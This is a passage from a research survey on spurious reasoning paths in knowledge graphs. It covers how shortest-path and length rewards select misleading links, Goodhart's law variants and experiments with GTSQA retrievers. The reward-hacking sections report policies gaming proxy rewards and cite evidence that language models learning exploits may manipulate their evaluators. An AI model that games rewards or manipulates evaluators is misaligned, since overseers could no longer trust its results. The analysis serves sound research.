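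The scores put the paths in a sensible order. Many people meet their friends while studying, so a friend's university is weak evidence. Sharing a country of birth with someone who once visited MIT is almost no evidence, and in a graph with millions of Americans the last score would be close to 1. The teacher's score of 0 is slightly too low. Jiang and colleagues argue that Tom must have been educated where his teacher works, but teachers change jobs and some give private lessons.

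The measure can also distinguish two paths that pass through the same entities. In UMLS, a small graph of medical categories, both "physical object" and "biomedical occupation or discipline" have an "issue in" link to "occupation or discipline", so following "issue in" forwards and then backwards leads from the first category to the second. Jiang and colleagues compare this to concluding that A causes C because A and C both cause B. The graph also has an "issue in" link from "occupation or discipline" to "biomedical occupation or discipline", so following the relation forwards twice leads to the same category. A variant of the measure that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most reasonable, gives the forward-and-back path 0.01 and the forward path 0.99.

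### Reliable but irrelevant paths

Path Spuriousness detects coincidence, but a path can be reliable and still irrelevant. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that correctly predicted the actor Chuck Connors's manner of death as "natural causes", using a path based on the cities where people were born and died. Lv and colleagues note that those cities have nothing to do with the manner of death. The path works because most people die of natural causes.

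If 80% of the people in a graph died of natural causes, any path from Connors to a broad mix of other people, and then to their manner of death, would be right about 80% of the time. Its Path Spuriousness would be about 0.2, much better than the score for Tom's friends. Subtracting the success rate of a random guess would expose this path, but the measure doesn't do this.

The direct link from Gregory to "saint" scores even better. If the graph lists no other canonization status for him, the only way to follow that relation from Gregory ends at the correct answer about his grandchild, so the score is $1 - 1/1 = 0$, the best possible. Jiang and colleagues designed the measure for single-relation queries, not questions like this one, but the problem is general because any path with only one version scores 0 if it reaches a correct answer. Letting the starting entity vary as well would help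 here, because the count would then include saints whose grandchildren were not saints.

This weakness matters most in graphs with few links, where there is little to swap. Jiang and colleagues' version of NELL-995, one of the five graphs they used, has an average of 1.6 links per entity. The seven path-finding systems they tested on it had nearly the same average scores, between 77 and 82 out of 100. Jiang and colleagues suspect that most paths in that graph have few valid substitutes.

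Missing facts distort the measure in the opposite direction. If the graph lacked the fact that Tom attended the high school, the path through Dave would count as a failure. The teacher path would then score 1/2, the same as the friend path, even though Tom's education had not changed. If instead Tom had also studied at Stanford and an editor added that fact, the friend path's score would fall from 1/2 to 0. Large graphs normally have such gaps. When Jiang and colleagues turn the measure into a training reward, they give answers missing from the graph an estimated plausibility instead of zero. They also assume that every recorded fact is correct, and acknowledge that errors in the graph would bias the measure.

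To check the measure, Jiang and colleagues applied it to AMIE+, a program that finds general rules in a graph and uses them to draw new conclusions. They expected rule-based paths to be the most reasonable, and AMIE+ scored better than every path-finding system on all five graphs. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because AMIE+ selects rules partly by how often their conclusions hold in the graph, which is close to what Path Spuriousness counts. The agreement shows that the measure captures reliability but leaves open whether reliable paths are relevant.

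### Valid shortcuts and inverse relations

A shortcut, meaning a path shorter than the question's reference path, is not always spurious. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example "Which country is home to the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge?" The reference path goes from the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge to the municipality of Emmen, and then to the Netherlands. Wikidata also has a "country" link directly from the village to the Netherlands, which answers the question just as well.

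This shortcut, like the one in the Gregory question, skips the intermediate links and applies the last relation directly to the starting entity. Skipping them works for Nieuw-Weerdinge because a village normally belongs to the same country as the region around it, but it fails for Gregory because people don't inherit canonization status from their grandparents. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether "country" carries over along "located in" links and whether "canonization status" carries over along "child" links, since neither path length nor the pattern of links distinguishes them.

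A harder case is a question that asks which instrument Francis Lickerish and the child of Yehonatan Geffen both play. Cattaneo and colleagues found that Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, while the query about Geffen's child returns guitar, piano and voice, so the answer is the guitar. If we assume the question has an answer, the single link from Lickerish to "guitar" is a valid shortcut to it. But the link doesn't show that both people play the guitar, because it contains no information about Geffen's child. Cattaneo and colleagues call such questions non-minimal and excluded them from their test set, but about a quarter of their training questions are of this type.

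Inverse relations create valid alternative paths of equal length. Wikidata has both "child" and "father", so a link in either direction can record that Gregory was the father of Vrtanes. If the graph has both links for both generations, there are $2 \times 2 = 4$ paths from Gregory to his grandson Husik, and all four mean the same thing. A strict comparison with one reference path would count the other three as mistakes.

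Whether a path that follows a relation and then its inverse is spurious depends on the relation. Going from a person to their father and then to his children is a good way to find siblings, as in the Justin Bieber example, but going from a person to their country of birth and then to everyone else born there finds millions of strangers. *Reward on Path* calls a parent–children path spurious for the question "Who were Demeter's siblings?", and prefers a path that uses Freebase's own "siblings" relation. That judgment is debatable, because siblings are people with the same parents. By the definition used here the path is valid, though it needs a filter to remove Demeter herself and any half-siblings.

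### Annotated queries, mined rules and human judgement

One way to decide which paths are valid is to record a formal query with each question. For GTSQA, Cattaneo and colleagues gave a language model a small part of the graph and had it write a question, list the triples needed to answer it, and translate the question into SPARQL, a language for querying graphs. A program then ran the query and discarded the item if the results did not include the proposed answer, or if the query did not use one of the listed triples. For the test set, they kept only questions that another language model answered correctly twice when given those triples. Two people then judged each of 150 test questions for fluency, clarity and agreement with the query, and they never both reported a serious problem with a question on the same point.

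These checks make it likely that the recorded path is adequate, but they don't find every other adequate path. If the recorded path were the only standard, the direct link from Nieuw-Weerdinge would wrongly count as an error, and perhaps so would a "father" link in place of a "child" link.

A recorded path can also fail to establish its answer. In *HiddenPathQA*, Jo and Choi (2026) reviewed 7,615 candidate questions by hand and kept 1,055. One of these questions is which disease betaxolol hydrochloride can treat, and its recorded path has three links: the drug physically interacts with a receptor, a gene encodes the receptor, and the gene is genetically associated with arterial hypertension. Betaxolol does treat hypertension, but the path doesn't establish this, because a drug that stimulates the receptor also physically interacts with it and could have the opposite effect from one that blocks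 it. The reviewers checked that each question fairly summarized its path, which doesn't test whether the path proves the answer.

Jo and Choi rejected a similar question about thalidomide and multiple myeloma because Wikidata has a direct link stating that the drug treats the disease. This was reasonable, since they wanted questions that need several links, but the direct link is much better evidence than the three-link path through a protein and a gene.

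Using mined rules as the standard takes less work. A program searches the graph for patterns, such as "people play the instrument that their occupation uses", and gives each one a confidence, roughly the share of cases where the conclusion holds. Unlike Path Spuriousness, this confidence is calculated over many starting entities. To compare it with human judgement, Lv and colleagues had experts rate samples of 500 patterns from 0 (unreasonable) to 1 (reasonable). Patterns with a confidence below 1% had an average rating of 0.005, and those with a higher confidence averaged 0.216. A confidence below 1% is therefore a good reason to reject a pattern, but a higher one is only weak evidence that the pattern is reasonable. Patterns that the program had not found averaged 0.069, so it must have missed some reasonable ones.

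One pattern that passed the threshold infers that someone acted in a film because they are married to its producer. It gives the right answer for *Veer-Zaara*, whose producer, Aditya Chopra, is married to the actor Rani Mukherjee. But they married ten years after the film came out, and the raters scored the pattern 0. Confidence doesn't reflect this kind of flaw, because it only measures how often the conclusion is true.

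People can judge whether a connecting relation is spurious, but they are inconsistent. For their main ratings, Lv and colleagues asked annotators to rate up to ten real paths per pattern as reasonable, partially reasonable or unreasonable. The path "Sheryl Crow is a guitarist, and guitarists use guitars" received full marks as a reason to think that she plays the guitar, but the same path for Carly Simon received half marks. Averaging the ratings reduces this noise. When Lv and colleagues scored whole reasoning systems from 0 to 100, scores based on these averages differed from direct ratings of the systems' own paths by 1.8 points on average, while scores based on mined rules differed by 12 to 19. The direct ratings also came from people, so this comparison can't detect mistakes that people tend to share, such as accepting the betaxolol path because the answer is right.

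The wording of the question matters as well. Zhou and colleagues asked 16 people to choose the more "natural" path in each of the same 59 pairs of ConceptNet paths, without defining the word. The raters were unanimous on only two pairs, and 70.1% of individual answers matched the majority choice. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because both paths in a pair could be equally good or equally bad.

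More detailed instructions can introduce their own bias. The scoring guide in *GraphWalker* (2026), a system that explores a graph to answer questions, gives its top mark only to a path that is semantically valid and "the most efficient route to the answer". The validity requirement should rule out Gregory's link to "saint". But under the efficiency requirement, the two-link path from Nieuw-Weerdinge through Emmen would score lower than the direct link, although both are valid and the longer path follows the question more closely.

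## How optimising path length selects spurious links, and whether this is Goodhart's law

A rater who marks down a valid path for having one link too many does little harm, but a program that applies the same preference to every question and candidate path does more, because it will find whatever short connections the graph contains. Three derivations, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, show how this favours spurious links.

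### A new link never hurts

Adding a link can't lengthen any shortest path. A new link $\ell$ leaves every existing path in place, so for every pair $s$ and $t$

$$d_{\mathcal{G} \cup \{\ell\}}(s,t) \le d_{\mathcal{G}}(s,t).$$

If a developer scores a graph by the average distance between its entities, where lower is better, adding a link never worsens the score, even if the link is false. It always improves the score when the two entities had no direct link, because the distance between them falls to 1. The best-scoring graph therefore links every entity to every other, which makes it useless because a link no longer distinguishes any pair from the rest.

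Jhajj and Lin's measure of surprise has the same property. In their example, Joe Biden has a surprise of 5 in the context "Canada" because no path leads to him. A false "has leader" link from Canada to Biden would lower this to 1, the same as Trudeau and Harper, and would not raise any other entity's distance.

Rewards for connectedness have the same weakness. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write its solution to a maths or programming problem as a graph, listing for each step the earlier steps it depends on. One reward is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. Another is 1 if a directed path leads from the starting conditions to the answer. A model that listed every earlier step as a dependency of each step would get full marks on both, whatever the steps contained. Liu's group added safeguards against such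 exploits. Format rewards limit which steps may link to which (for instance, a step that restates given information can't depend on anything), and the graph rewards can raise the score of a correct solution but not a wrong one.

Liu and colleagues' larger model scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, when trained with the full method. Without the safeguard that ties graph rewards to correct answers, it scored 32.5%. Removing only the reward for connectedness lowered the score to 45.1% and made the solutions about 60% longer. So a reward for connectedness can help as a minor term alongside a reward for the right answer, although Liu and colleagues did not report how many of the links in these graphs were real dependencies.

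The inequality assumes that adding a link doesn't change the lengths of existing links. In the fact-checking method of Ciampaglia and colleagues, a path is longer if it passes through entities with many links, so a new link can lengthen other paths. In the earlier example of the actor and the director, a ninth link for the production company would raise the product of the link counts from 40 to 45. But a direct link always gets the maximum score under that method, so linking every entity to every other would still be optimal.

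To penalise a false link, an objective needs to measure something besides closeness, for example by adding a penalty for every link or listing unrelated pairs that should stay far apart. Most of the systems described so far can't add links, so for them the inequality applies to mistakes already in the graph. A false link can shorten the shortest path but can't lengthen it, while a missing link can lengthen the path or leave none, which a developer may notice as a wrong answer.

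### Rare errors crowd the shortest distance

Suppose a graph has 1,000 pairs of entities that are related in the relevant sense and 1,000,000 pairs that aren't. All the related pairs have a direct link, and so do 0.1% of the unrelated pairs, because of errors. That sounds like a low error rate, but 0.1% of a million is 1,000, so half of all direct links are false. In general, with $N_r$ related pairs, $N_u$ unrelated pairs and a false-link rate of $\varepsilon$, the false share of direct links is

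$$\frac{\varepsilon N_u}{N_r + \varepsilon N_u}.$$

| False-link rate | False direct links | Share of direct links that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 91% |

The share of false connections also rises if related pairs seldom have a direct link. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 related pairs have one, and valid three-link chains join the other 900. At an error rate of 0.1%, a search that takes the closest pairs first will return 1,000 false connections and 100 true ones before it reaches any of the chains.

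Real graphs of facts do better than this. YAGO's accuracy of 95% would correspond here to about 53 false links, or one for every 19,000 unrelated pairs. Such low rates are possible because editors and extraction programs mostly consider pairs of entities that some source mentions together, rather than every possible pair. A program that proposes links by comparing all pairs loses this protection. Accuracy also doesn't account for true links that are irrelevant to the question, such as Gregory's link to "saint".

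A direct link in the example is still strong evidence that a pair is related, raising the probability from 0.1% to 50%. Across all pairs, the correlation between being linked and being related is 0.71. But once a program looks only at pairs with a direct link, distance cannot distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones, because it is 1 for all of them.

### Early luck compounds

Because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever paid off, it matters which paths a policy happens to try first. Suppose that, for one question, a policy takes a one-link spurious path with probability 0.3 and a three-link valid path with probability 0.1, and fails to reach the answer with probability 0.6. It is a softmax policy: it keeps a score for each option, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax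 Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the score $\theta_a$ of option $a$, which is the push that training gives to that score:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi_a \,(r_a - \bar{r}).$$

Here $\pi_a$ is the option's probability, $r_a$ its reward, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward under the current policy. If the reward for reaching the answer is 1, the average is 0.4, and the push on the spurious path is $0.3 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.18$. If the reward is 1/length, the average is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$.

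| Outcome | Probability | Push if reaching the answer pays 1 | Push if it pays 1/length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious path, one link | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Valid path, three links | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Failure | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.20 |

When both paths earn a reward of 1, the gradient on the spurious path's score is three times as large because the policy tries that path three times as often. If we follow these gradients in small steps, the valid path's probability first rises to 0.12 as failures become less common. Then it falls, because the spurious path's score keeps growing faster and the probabilities must add up to 1. By the time failures are down to 1%, the policy takes the spurious path 95% of the time and the valid one 4% of the time, even though both earned the same reward throughout.

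The inverse-length reward is worse from the start. The valid path at first earns exactly the average reward, so training leaves its score unchanged, and as soon as the average rises above one third, training lowers that score. Real systems use length in this way. DeepPath's reward has an inverse-length term, and *LengthPath* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier systems made path efficiency part of the reward.

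Other questions can correct the policy. Suppose it faces many questions of the same form, where the valid path is always right and the spurious direct link is right for a share $s$ of them. If the reward for reaching the answer is 1, the valid path's score initially keeps pace with the direct link's only if the direct link fails on at least half the questions ($s \le 0.5$). In the long run the valid path wins whenever $s$ is below 1, because it earns more reward on average and, as Mei and colleagues prove, idealised training of this kind converges to the best option. Their bound on the remaining shortfall after $t$ steps is $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point. If that probability dips to 0.01 instead of 0.1, the bound is 100 times larger.

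With the inverse-length reward, the policy may never recover. The valid path gives a reward of one third on every question, while the direct link gives $s$ on average, so even a direct link that is right only 40% of the time has a higher average reward. More training then makes the policy more likely to choose the direct link.

In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) described the same feedback loop in a system that translates commands into small programs. One command told a man with a yellow hat to move to the left of a woman dressed in blue. A spurious program moved the person in the red shirt to position 1, which produced the same scene as the correct program. The researchers found that, on average, at least 1,600 programs per example gave the right result, but almost none captured the meaning of the command. Because spurious programs are so numerous, training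 usually finds one first and then explores near it. Perfect exploration alone would not fix this, because if the policy gives a spurious program 100 times the probability of the correct one, about 99% of the gradient goes towards the spurious one, although both earn the same reward.

Guu and colleagues also found that short programs start with a large advantage, and the same is true of short paths. Suppose every entity has nine links and the policy can also choose to stop, which makes ten options at each step. An untrained policy that picks at random has a 1 in 100 chance of following a particular one-link path and then stopping, and a 1 in 10,000 chance for a particular three-link path. If it tries 1,000 paths, it will miss the three-link one about nine times out of ten. The advantage is smaller in the fixed-length walk that Lin and colleagues use, because staying in place counts as a step.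 Over three steps, every particular walk has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the one-link path is only three times as likely as the three-link path, since the policy can follow its link at any of the three steps. Lin's group cites Guu's for the lock-in problem and counters it by randomly hiding some links during training.

### From correlation to collapse

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Path objectives fit this definition only if several conditions hold, some of which are easier to accept than others.

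For Goodhart's law to apply, path length and reaching the answer must be proxies for something else. They are, since developers such as Xiong and colleagues prefer short paths because they expect them to be reliable. The proxy must also have been informative before anyone optimised it. It was in the example with a million unrelated pairs and in most of the tests by Ciampaglia and colleagues, where true claims usually outscored false ones. It isn't informative for every kind of question, which matters for the objections below. Finally, something must select strongly on the proxy. Breadth-first search does this in the most extreme way, by returning only paths of minimum length, and reinforcement learning does it gradually.

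The harder premise is that selection leads to the cases where the proxy and the target come apart, even though the two are correlated overall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general point: a positive correlation in some reference distribution doesn't show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, has a small example with a language model that can give three outputs:

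| Output | Initial probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare "hack" | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature that is strongest in the rare output. Under the initial probabilities, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, so the reward looks like a very good proxy. Gans then increases how strongly training favours high rewards. According to the formula, average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 as the model moves from the mediocre output to the good one, then falls towards 0.4 as it moves to the rare one. In a graph where most short paths are fine, a direct but irrelevant link acts like the rare output.

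In the softmax example with equal rewards, the correlation between earning the reward and taking the valid path collapses from 0.41 at the start to 0.02 by the time failures are down to 1%. The high success rate alone doesn't explain this, because the correlation would be 0.44 if the valid path, rather than the spurious one, had ended up with 95% of the walks. So the example satisfies the definition, but it doesn't show whether real systems behave the same way. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking this correlation over a moving window during training and treating a drift towards zero or below as a warning sign. Doing this for paths would require someone to judge whether each path is valid, and developers turned to proxies because they lacked such judgements.

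### Four variants, applied to paths

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. If the measure is the goal plus a random error, the cases with the highest measure tend to have both a good value of the goal and an error that raises the measure. The direct links in the example with 1,000 related pairs are a discrete version of this, since half of them are mistakes. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is the mildest of the four, and in the example picking a linked pair is still 500 times better than picking a pair at random.

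Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind-speed instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. For paths, the extreme is a single link. A two-link path is generally better evidence than a six-link path, but a single link from Gregory can't establish anything about his grandchild, because it doesn't reach the grandchild. Shortening a path stops making it more reliable once it has only as many links as the question needs. Developers who choose a criterion on WebQSP, where no test question needs more than two links, have little chance to see this happen.

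In causal Goodhart, the optimiser's own action breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. Normally an editor adds a link because a fact is true, and the link shortens the distance, so a short distance is evidence of the fact. If a program adds a link in order to shorten the distance, the link may not represent a true fact. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes the grades, which raises the measure without improving learning. Causal Goodhart requires the ability to change the graph, so a retriever or policy that only reads a fixed graph can't produce it.

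Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent with its own goals. This could be an outsider who plants false relations in a graph, since a shortest-path criterion would select a planted direct link over a longer true chain. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) studies this kind of planting. The trained policy is a weaker candidate for the other agent. Manheim and Garrabrant do include cases where a regulator uses incentives to bring an agent's goals closer to a metric, but a path-finding policy has no goals apart from its reward, and the regressional and extremal variants already explain what it does.

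### When the law is strong, weak or benign

Optimising a flawed proxy doesn't always backfire. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy. They model optimisation by keeping only cases with $M > m$ and raising the threshold $m$ as far as it will go. Four outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Average goal among the selected cases | Correlation of goal and measure among them |
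|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | No condition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | No condition |

If the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the result is benign. With variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the average goal among the selected cases grows like

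$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m.$$

For $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0$, the factor is 0.8, so each extra point on the measure brings 0.8 of a point on the goal, however far the optimisation goes. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail (very large values are not very rare) and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Increasing the measure then selects almost entirely for discrepancy, and the goal falls to zero.

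El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier worked out how selective one can safely be when the discrepancy has a heavy tail and is independent of the goal. As a rule of thumb, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.9. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation has to be about 0.99995. The terms vary between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law strong when the correlation among the top cases turns negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" for the case where the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, while Majka and El-Mhamdi's table of results lists that case as no Goodhart effect.

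None of these theorems applies directly to paths. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider only continuous distributions, whereas path length is a whole number that can't go below 1, and a path's validity is closer to a yes or no. A rough equivalent is to measure the share of valid paths among all answer-reaching paths with at most $k$ links, and lower $k$ to 1. For the question about the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge, the direct "country" link is valid, so a preference for short paths does no harm. For the question about Gregory's grandchild, the share of valid paths at $k = 1$ is zero, which corresponds to the strong law. For a set that mixes the two kinds of question, the share will be somewhere in between, so the outcome depends at least as much on the questions as on the criterion.

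Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case applies here in one respect. On questions that need several links, the error in the length measure isn't independent of validity. One-link paths score best on length but can't be valid unless the question allows a shortcut.

The harm from optimising a proxy also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, with a suitable proxy, an agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities can do better than the status quo, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". A program that takes three steps through a fixed graph is about as constrained as an optimiser can be, and the worst it can do is give a bad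 reason for an answer or a wrong answer to the next question.

### Reward hacking and shortcut learning

Reward hacking is a neighbouring term that is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it when a policy raises its proxy reward while the quantity the proxy was meant to estimate stays flat or gets worse. A stricter definition by Skalse and co-authors, as summarised in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), requires the true reward to get worse. If the target is a valid path, the softmax example with equal rewards meets both definitions, because the average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.99 while the probability of the valid path falls from 0.10 to 0.04. If the developer only wanted correct answers to that one question, accuracy improves from 40% to 99% and there is no reward hacking.

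Shortcut learning is a broader idea. It means relying on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. It can happen without any reward, for instance in a classifier trained on labelled pictures. "Shortcut" here does not refer to path length, and a path that is a shortcut may be valid. A retriever that learns to look up the status of whoever the question names has learned a shortcut in this sense. A policy that drifts towards the same link under an endpoint reward has also learned a shortcut, and it has hacked its reward as well.

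Wang and colleagues explain that tests of the answer alone can't catch either problem because they don't distinguish a sound derivation from a fabricated one. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. They also review evidence that language models which learn small exploits can go on to manipulate their evaluators. That concern hardly applies to a path-finder on a fixed graph, because it can't influence its evaluator.

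Researchers who work on path-finding in knowledge graphs, including Lin and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, call the problem "spurious paths". They don't usually refer to Goodhart's law, so applying it here is an interpretation. The term "reward hacking" has begun to appear in work that combines graphs with language models. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) uses the term for what happens on questions with several links when training rewards only correct answers, and *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for a program that fabricated retrieval results.

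### Are shortest-path labels only noisy labels?

The objections are most serious for retrievers trained on shortest paths, such as SubgraphRAG. Their developers compute the labels once, before training. The retriever learns to reproduce those labels. It can't change them or the graph, and it gets no separate reward for choosing short paths. On this view, the labels are sometimes wrong, which is common in training data, and calling that Goodhart's law adds nothing.

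Shortest-path errors are much more harmful than ordinary label noise because they all favour paths with fewer links. Suppose 1,000 training questions ask about the canonization status of someone's grandchild, and in 600 of them the grandparent has the same status. The shortest-path label for the first step is then "canonization status" 600 times and "child" 400 times. A retriever that learns these frequencies will rank the wrong relation first, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the error. If the labels for those 600 questions were instead replaced with random choices from 20 relations, "child" would still be the label about 430 times, and every other relation only about 30 times. A retriever could then learn the right relation even though most of the examples were corrupted.

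They do so because of an optimisation before training begins, when only the shortest paths that reach an answer are kept. This is selection on a proxy, and it can cause the regressional and extremal effects without anyone changing the graph. The objection is right about the later stage, however, because training the retriever passes the error on without selecting any further for short paths.

Another objection is that Goodhart's law is about measures that *cease* to be good under pressure, whereas path length was never a good guide to questions about grandchildren. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, distinguishes three kinds of failure and counts all of them as causes of Goodhart problems. An optimiser may have been wrong about a relationship from the start (a learning failure), right about it until circumstances changed (a transfer failure),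 or right until its own intervention broke the relationship (a non-interference failure). Shortest-path labels for questions with several links would be a learning failure, or a transfer failure if the developer carried the practice over from a set of simple questions where it worked. A program that adds links to shorten distances would be a non-interference failure, which is the closest of the three to what Goodhart observed in monetary policy.

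Mateusz's typology is very broad, though. If every mistaken belief about how a measure relates to a goal counts, then most modelling errors are instances of Goodhart's law, and the name carries little information. Manheim and Garrabrant's requirement that optimisation *cause* the collapse is more useful. By that standard, there is a good case that Goodhart's law applies to policies trained on endpoint or length rewards. For shortest-path labels, it applies to selecting the labels but not to the training that follows.

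Whether the problem is called bad labelling or Goodhart's law matters in practice, because the two diagnoses predict different results. If the problem is only bad labels, the share of valid paths should depend on how many labels are wrong, and replacing those labels should fix it. If the cause is optimisation pressure, the share should rise at first and then fall as training continues or the weight on length increases, and stopping early or reducing that weight would help. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures such a fall as the true reward at full optimisation pressure minus the true reward at its peak. In the softmax example with equal rewards, the probability of the valid path peaks at 0.12 and falls to 0.04 by the time failures reach 1%, a drop of 0.08.

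Language models have shown a curve of this shape. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as they optimised a model harder against a learned reward, the proxy score kept rising while the score under a "gold" standard peaked and then fell. That gold standard was a fixed model standing in for human judgement. For paths, researchers could use recorded ground-truth subgraphs as the gold standard, as long as they also credited other valid paths to the same answer.

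## What training on shortest paths does to reasoning

Cattaneo and colleagues built such a gold standard, GTSQA, and used it to measure how much harm shortest-path labels do. The retrievers they tested can only read the graph, so none of the harm comes from links the retrievers added.

GTSQA has 32,099 questions, including 1,622 for testing. The questions come from a 2015 extract of Wikidata with 2.5 million entities and 535 relations. Cattaneo's group checked each question's query and dropped questions that relied on facts no longer in Wikidata. Only 10% to 25% of the candidates passed. In the final filter, GPT-4o-mini had to answer each test question from the required triples, which removed only eight questions.

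The researchers sort questions by the longest chain of links from an entity in the question to the answer. The question "Which company, established by Henry Herbert Collier, is headquartered in Plumstead?" needs two triples but counts as one-link, because Collier and Plumstead are each one link from the company.

### How many required facts lie on a shortest path

The researchers compared the required triples with all the triples on shortest paths between the question's entities and the answer. These are the averages per question:

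| Links in longest chain | Test questions | Required triples | Shortest-path triples | Required triples on a shortest path | Shortest-path triples that are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 521 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 100% | 91% |
| Two | 601 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 90% | 53% |
| Three | 450 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 55% | 30% |
| Four | 50 | 4.0 | 100.4 | 27.5% | 13% |

For one-link questions, the labels are nearly perfect. For two-link questions, they still include most of the required triples, but also many others, because several paths of the same minimal length often lead to the answer. The number of these paths grows roughly exponentially with distance. The labels omit required triples only when there is a shortcut, as in the Gregory question, since otherwise the correct path would itself be one of the shortest. Shortcuts become a serious problem at three links, and at four links more than 72% of the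 required triples lie off every shortest path.

The 13% in the last row averages each question's percentage, which makes the labels look better than they are. A four-link question has on average about 100 triples on its shortest paths, of which only 1.1 are required. About 1% of the triples from all 50 questions combined are required.

Some mismatches are valid shortcuts, like the direct "country" link from the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge, so the overlap overstates how often shortest paths give bad reasons. Cattaneo and colleagues ran two more experiments to see whether the mismatches affect answers.

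### Answering from shortest paths alone

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini received all the triples on the shortest paths and answered the test questions. Its accuracy fell sharply as the number of links in the question increased. Across question shapes, its accuracy correlated strongly with the share of required triples it received. The model had already answered every one of the longer questions correctly from the required triples, so they were not too hard for it.

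This result is bad for shortest paths but partly reassuring about language models. Every shortest path ends at the answer, so the answer was always in the prompt. A model that accepted any path to a plausible entity would probably have done well at every distance. GPT-4o-mini often failed, which suggests that spurious paths frequently made it miss the right answer rather than reach it for a bad reason. The experiment doesn't show why, because the prompts for the longer questions both lacked required triples and contained many more irrelevant ones, and either could confuse a model.

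### Training the same retrievers on better labels

The other experiment tested the labels directly. Cattaneo and colleagues trained SR, RoG and SubgraphRAG on GTSQA, once with shortest paths as labels and once with the ground-truth paths. They averaged three training runs for each version and had GPT-5-mini write the answers. In this table, the first number in each cell is for shortest-path labels and the second for ground-truth labels:

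| Measure | SR | RoG | SubgraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct answer (hits) | 45.33% → 51.75% | 64.22% → 67.47% | 75.11% → 78.24% |
| Required triples that it retrieved (recall) | 23.74% → 30.22% | 46.38% → 54.69% | 75.39% → 79.09% |
| Retrieved triples that were required (precision) | 3.84% → 3.44% | 10.00% → 24.04% | 1.21% → 1.29% |
| Answers among the retrieved triples | 36.36% → 49.39% | 70.68% → 71.84% | 80.46% → 84.36% |

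Ground-truth labels improved hits by 3 to 6 percentage points for all three retrievers, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The gains were similar when the older GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

RoG retrieved the answer about equally often with either set of labels, and the difference of about one point could be chance. But with shortest-path labels, only 10% of the triples it retrieved were required, compared with 24% with ground-truth labels. The scores for its final answers differed modestly, so evaluating only the answers would have understated the effect of the labels on which triples RoG retrieved.

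GPT-5-mini's own knowledge also hides some of the damage. It answered 31.44% of the questions correctly without retrieval. When SR was trained on shortest paths, the triples it retrieved contained only 36% of the answers, yet GPT-5-mini got 45% of the questions right, presumably because it already knew some answers or guessed them.

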